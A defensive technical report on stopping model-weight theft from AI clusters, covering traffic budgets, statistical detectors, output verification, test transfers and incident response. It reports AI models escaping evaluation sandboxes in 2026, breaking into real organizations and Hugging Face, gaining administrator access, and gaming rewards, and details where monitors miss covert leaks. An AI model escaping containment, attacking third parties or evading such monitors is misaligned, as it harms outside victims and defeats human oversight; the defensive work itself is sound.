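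The study covered 230 billion lookups and found 59 confirmed cases of hidden communication. At a US national laboratory, the method flagged 433 domains in about seven years of records. Two were hidden channels that staff had set up to get free Wi-Fi elsewhere. The system did not flag a domain again once an analyst had checked it, so the laboratory would have had about one new domain a week to investigate, which is manageable for such a strict limit. A training cluster has far fewer legitimate destinations, so its workload should be smaller.

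Weights are so large that their budget can be much looser. At 4 kB a day, transferring 2 TB would take more than a million years. A budget of 550 MB a day would make the transfer take ten years. If the smallest useful copy is 125 GB, the budget would have to be 34 MB a day to make it take as long.

What matters is the part of the budget that legitimate traffic leaves unused, and a longer period makes that part smaller. Suppose the reference job's daily total averages 5 GB with a standard deviation of 0.5 GB, and the defender sets each budget five standard deviations above the average:

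- A daily budget would be 7.5 GB. It would leave 2.5 GB unused on a typical day, or about 910 GB a year.
- A yearly budget would be 1,825 GB + 5 × 0.5 GB × √365, or about 1,873 GB. It would leave about 48 GB unused in the whole year.

A thief limited to the unused part of the budget would need a little over two years to take 2 TB under the daily budget and about 42 years under the yearly one. The defender should use both, because with only a yearly budget, a fast theft could finish before anyone compared the totals. The yearly figure also assumes that days vary independently and that the average is correct.

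Paxson and colleagues point out that a limit on each destination doesn't limit the total. A hundred destinations limited to 50 MB a day each could receive 5 GB a day. The defender therefore also needs one budget for all traffic leaving the boundary, and a rule that each new destination's allowance comes out of that budget.

### E-processes

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it is certain to raise one if it runs long enough. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the defender can check after every measurement, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

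The test works like a series of fair bets against the assumption that there is no theft. The evidence starts at 1, and after each measurement the defender multiplies it by a factor whose average is at most 1 if there is no theft. Ville's inequality guarantees that, without theft, the evidence has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone checks it.

For example, suppose the defender has found that 10 percent of normal hours have a residual above a certain level. The defender multiplies the evidence by 3 after an hour above that level, and by 7/9 after any other hour. In normal operation the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If a leak raises the share of high hours to 30 percent, the evidence reaches 100 after about 30 hours. With σ at 10 GB, a leak of about 7.6 GB per hour would raise the share that much.

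The guarantee depends on the 10 percent being right. It has to hold whatever happened in the previous hours, so if traffic is correlated from hour to hour, the figure must be higher after a busy hour. It also has to come from a period without theft, because a theft in progress would count as normal traffic. After a long quiet period, the evidence may have fallen far below 1, which delays an alarm. The defender can start new e-processes at intervals, but they have to share the same 1 percent chance of a false alarm.

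### Checking outputs that have to leave

The tests described so far count bytes, which works best on systems that need to send out little data. Inference servers have to send out large amounts of text, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in that text without sending any extra bytes. Published work on checking model outputs is about inference servers, not training clusters.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues) proposes checking some of a model's answers by generating them again. A model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If a trusted log keeps the question, the answer and the seed, a separate server can run the same model and check whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Because of small rounding differences, about 2 percent of tokens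 had more than one acceptable value.

Replaying an answer takes less computation than writing one, because the second server can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The server can also check just a sample of answers. If 1 percent of answers carried stolen data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The test counts how many tokens the checker would have accepted at each position, which limits how much information the text could carry, whatever method is used to hide it. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the possible leak to less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of tokens. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

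This slowdown of at least 200-fold was found using ordinary conversations. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that hostile prompts reduced it to between 60-fold and 118-fold, depending on the model. The method also assumes that the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, that the thief can't predict which answers it will check, and that the data has no other way out.

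Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine suspicious tokens over time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used an e-process, which caught simple attacks without false alarms. Between 41 and 87 percent of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch, so counting mismatches would not have been enough, and they also measured how hard each one was to explain by rounding. They learned what was normal from 250 harmless answers per model, and set the chance of any false alarm at no more than 1 percent.

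The failures occurred when the thief also knew the seed. The table shows how many series of 250 answers set off an alarm at three leak rates. Two of the models are dense and two are mixture-of-experts.

| Model | Mismatched tokens in harmless answers | Alarms at the lowest leak rate | Alarms at the middle rate | Alarms at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (dense) | 0.40% | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
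| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 0.55% | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

Noise hides theft here, as it does at a boundary. The test missed nearly every attack on the mixture-of-experts models, which had three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the dense ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute this to the architecture itself. A busy service sends far more than 250 answers, so longer monitoring might catch some of the missed attacks, but not those whose mismatches stay within the range that the test treats as normal.

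Even the missed leaks were slow. If the thief controlled every server, a service that writes 100 billion words a day would leak about 0.5 GB a day at 0.03 bits per token, and 2 TB would take around ten years. At ten times the volume it would take one year, and a compressed copy would take less time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also note that such low rates do not protect small secrets.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal by Petrie and Mühlhäuser, applies the same idea to checking whether agreements about the use of AI computing are being followed. All network traffic would pass through a checkpoint, and the operator would have to show that randomly chosen outputs follow from permitted work. The better that work predicts an output, the less other information the output can carry. A training cluster could use a simple version of this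 by having a second, trusted machine repeat some of its evaluations and compare the results.

### The value of delay

A model stolen slowly may be worth little by the time the transfer finishes. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, which a security team has time to stop, and leaks that take months or years and may deliver an outdated model. If today's best model took 18 years to transfer, it would be nearly worthless to a competitor by the end. Age matters less if the concern is misuse, because a model that can help with a dangerous task can still do so after better models exist.

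Delay also gives the defender more chances to find the thief in other ways. Brown and colleagues modelled this with a fixed 0.1 percent chance of discovery each day, which gives a total chance of about 6 percent over 67 days and more than 99 percent over 18 years. The daily figure is an assumption, and their model doesn't account for a more active thief being easier to notice.

The defender can make slow theft harder by regularly rearranging the weights, as Redwood Research suggested, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a version of this and found that a thief could easily recover a single layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder.

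The weights change at every training step, so a slow transfer needs a source that stays the same for months. The reference job deletes most of its checkpoints, so the thief has to use one of the few that remain or keep a private copy somewhere inside the boundary. A private copy would be an unapproved file of 1 TB or more, which defenders can find through the storage inventory at any time during the transfer.

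## Testing the controls and responding to an alert

The detection times and caps for the reference job are only calculations, so the defender has to test the controls by trying to move data past them. SC-7(10), the US government control on which Thiergart and colleagues base their cap, requires such tests at a frequency the organization chooses. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, a list of controls for cloud services used by US agencies, includes SC-7(10) only in Class D, the baseline with the most controls, and sets no frequency.

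A company could therefore comply by testing once a year, which is too rare for a cluster whose network changes every week. In a technical report on an incident in its own research environment, OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It would make sense to check the outbound links automatically every day and after every network change, and to run full-size test transfers about once a month.

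### Four test transfers

The test data should be 2 TB of random bytes, in files the same size as those of a real checkpoint. Using real weights would be dangerous, because a test that got past the controls would leave a copy of the model outside the cluster. Random bytes are also better than zeros, which compression or deduplication could shrink to almost nothing in transit. Tests that send data out of the cluster should send it to a server the developer owns, so that the testers can measure how much arrived.

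| Test | Expected detection time | Data gone by then | Who should get the alert | What the limit should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB to an unapproved server inside the cluster, over ten minutes | Seconds to minutes | 200 GB per minute of delay | Security staff on call | No cap applies here |
| 2 TB checkpoint read with no entry in the transfer ledger | Immediate, or up to an hour if staff check the ledger hourly | None if storage refuses the read, otherwise all 2 TB | Security and storage staff | Storage should refuse the read |
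| Outbound transfer at the cap of 1 megabit per second | About 5 hours | About 1 GB | Security staff on call | No more than 10.8 GB should leave in a day |
| Outbound transfer of 25 MB per hour | About 17 days | About 10 GB | The analyst who reviews long-term totals | The cap should have no effect |

For each trial, the testers should record the actual detection time, how many bytes got out, who received the alert and whether the limit held. They should also record what the staff decided, because an alert is of little use if the person on call dismisses it.

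The test with the unapproved destination mostly measures delays from the collector, the alerting software and the people, because at this speed the packet samples should show the transfer within a twentieth of a second. The testers should repeat the test with an outside address. In that case, the boundary should block the first packet.

For the test at the cap, the testers should try to send data much faster than the cap allows and measure how much reaches the other side. They should have administrator rights on the sending machines, as an intruder might. They should also measure over short periods. At 1 megabit per second, only 7.5 MB should get through in the first minute, so a forgotten 1 GB burst allowance would be obvious then, but it would add less than a tenth to the daily total. The testers should also check that security alerts still get out while the link is full.

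The slow transfer checks the cumulative tests at the boundary. With hourly noise of 0.1 GB, a leak of 25 MB per hour has a roughly even chance of setting off an alarm by day 17 and a 98 percent chance by day 33. A full 2 TB copy would take about nine years at that rate, so the testers can stop long before it is complete. But they can run only about 11 of these trials a year. They can run many more by adding an artificial leak to recorded traffic and replaying it through the detector, although this checks only the statistics, not the counters or the staff.

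The staff on call shouldn't know when a test is coming. Someone outside their team should keep a sealed record of the test's time, size, destination and file fingerprints, and open it only after the staff have responded. Without that record, a thief could pass off a real theft as a test.

### How little ten trials prove

Suppose the defender runs the same test ten times and detects the transfer every time. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of ten detections in a row is p¹⁰. The lowest rate that still gives this result at least 5 percent of the time is

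- p¹⁰ = 0.05;
- p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

If a system detects the theft in all ten trials, its detection rate is at least 74 percent with 95 percent confidence, so it could still miss a quarter of all thefts. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence would take 299 trials without a miss, or almost 25 years at one trial a month, so the fast tests need to be automated. Results can be combined only while the system stays the same, and ten successes against one kind of transfer don't establish a detection rate for any other kind.

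### The summer 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI models reached the internet from test environments that their operators believed were closed. The models were taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks simulated computer systems so that developers can measure its abilities.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, and broke into the systems of three real organizations. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The earliest incident was in April, but neither company noticed until late July. Anthropic concluded that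 checking every internet path before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs in real time would both have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also let OpenAI's models reach the internet.

OpenAI's more serious incident happened in its own research environment. OpenAI (2026) says that the evaluation gave the models no direct internet access. They could, however, install software through an internal package service, which could itself reach the internet, and they got out by exploiting unknown flaws in it. The technical report gives these dates:

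| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Models reach the internet through the package service. An internal team notices disallowed access around this time. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator access to the service, and take it offline. |
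| July 7 | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt service. |
| July 8 | Models reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. |
| July 19 | An alert on unusual account activity starts a new investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to the Hugging Face break-in and begins containment. |

The models had internet access for 11 days before the alert on July 19. In that time, a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry 1.2 TB, more than the size of the serving version of the reference model. This environment would have passed an audit that checked only for direct connections.

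None of these companies reported that anyone had taken model weights, and Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its three incidents. But Platformer cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models copied their own weights after July 12. The models gained full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and 19.

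In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, no boundary failed, because the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models began taking unauthorised actions against real people and organizations on July 25. On July 28, security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the alert came up to three days after the activity began. AISI had relied on general monitoring that was not designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. Exfiltration tests should therefore measure the time until the alert separately from the time taken to respond to it.

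### Auditing the boundary

An audit should start by tracing every cable that leaves the cluster and comparing the results with the official list of links. The management network, the backup system, copies of storage at other sites and suppliers' maintenance connections are the easiest to overlook. The auditors then send a small file of known size over each link and check that the boundary's total rises by the same amount. If the file arrives but the total doesn't rise, the cap and the alarms don't cover that link.

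Because of OpenAI's incident, the list should also include internal services. Any service that internal machines can use and that can reach the outside counts as an outbound link, including package services, web caches and systems that forward logs. The auditors should also repeat the unscheduled read on the backup system.

Some other controls that FedRAMP lists are easy to turn into tests. One requires a boundary to stay secure when its equipment fails, so the auditors can switch off the boundary device and confirm that traffic stops. Another requires a documented purpose and duration for every exception to the traffic rules, so the auditors can look for exceptions that have expired.

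Counters need a similar check. If a server sends a 100 GB file over InfiniBand, the counters at both ends of the cable should rise by about 25.4 billion 4-byte words, including headers. A difference between the two ends could come from badly synchronised clocks or a faulty link, but the defender should treat it as possible tampering until someone finds the cause.

### Responding to an alert

After an alert, the cluster's network boundary should close before anyone investigates, except for a narrow path for security alerts. A tight cap on outbound bandwidth limits how much data gets out if closing is delayed. In 30 minutes, 225 MB can leave at 1 megabit per second, while 225 GB can leave at 1 gigabit per second, which might be more than a heavily compressed copy of the weights.

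**Preserving the records.** The most detailed counter readings and the old checkpoints soon disappear, and restarting a server erases its memory. Responders should save the counter readings, packet samples, boundary recordings and scheduler logs, along with any checkpoint that someone may have copied. In OpenAI's investigation, files preserved from an outside account that the models had used contained Hugging Face credentials, which helped the two companies discover that they were investigating the same incident.

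A crashed evaluation that loaded the weights twice may explain the alert, but responders still need to match the transfer to an approval in the ledger. Knowing which job caused the transfer isn't enough. On June 27, OpenAI's staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it continue, even though the evaluation was doing things that nobody had authorised.

**Isolating the source.** If there is no approval for the transfer, responders should disconnect the sending and receiving machines and cancel their credentials. They should do all of this at about the same time, because an intruder who notices one machine going offline may move to another. Isolating the receiving machine is just as important, because it may hold a complete copy of the weights. If the source is one of the reference job's servers, disconnecting it interrupts training until a spare takes over.

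Isolating one server may be enough if responders understand how the transfer happened. They should stop the whole training job if they can't find the source, doubt that the boundary is closed, or suspect that the model being trained was involved. They should also stop it if the intruder may control the scheduler or the fabric manager.

### Automatic blocking and the cost of a stop

Closing the boundary barely disrupts the reference job, because training doesn't need the outbound link and the 5 GB of logs and results that leave each day can be stored on disk until it reopens. Alarms for forbidden destinations are also the most reliable kind. Automatic blocking at the boundary is therefore reasonable, even if some alarms are false.

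Stopping the job is far more disruptive. Suppose each stop takes an hour, counting the work lost since the last checkpoint, the restart and a quick investigation. With 16,384 GPUs, that is 16,384 GPU-hours. If all 576 daily false alarms from a single test stopped the job, it would never make progress. Requiring two independent signs before stopping would reduce this to one false stop every 17 days, or about 0.25 percent of the job's time.

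A rough calculation shows how strong an alert must be to justify stopping the cluster. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, stopping it for an hour costs about $33,000. If losing the weights would cost $100 million, stopping is worthwhile when it has more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing the loss. If there is one real theft a year, an alarm from a single test has about a 1 in 210,000 chance of being real, which is far too low. An alert with two independent signs has about a 1 in 22 chance, which is easily high enough.

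For the fabric, the best automatic response is usually to close the boundary and page someone rather than stop the job, even when two signs agree. A copy that moves between two machines in the fabric is still inside the cluster, and it can't leave over the network once the boundary has closed. Stopping the job then prevents much less harm, so people have time to check first.

A narrower automatic block may also be safe. The network could refuse traffic between any two machines that the expected-traffic table doesn't list as a pair, since the job should never need that connection. This depends on the table being complete. If the table omits a backup connection, a routine link failure would stop the job.

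Developers have adopted similar rules since the summer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a deadline for the most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a deadline would prevent a long argument about whether to stop the reference job. Anthropic has automated the decision for individual evaluations, where stopping loses much less work than it would in a training run. Its classifier blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

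Longer stops can be justified too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research." Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In an unrelated case in February, it had discarded three days of training because the model was learning to game its rewards. Three days of the reference job would be about 1.2 million GPU-hours, equal to 72 of the one-hour stops.

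The defender should keep the boundary closed until they have repeated both the link audit and the test transfers. In OpenAI's incident, the models were back online the day after evaluations resumed with the rebuilt service.
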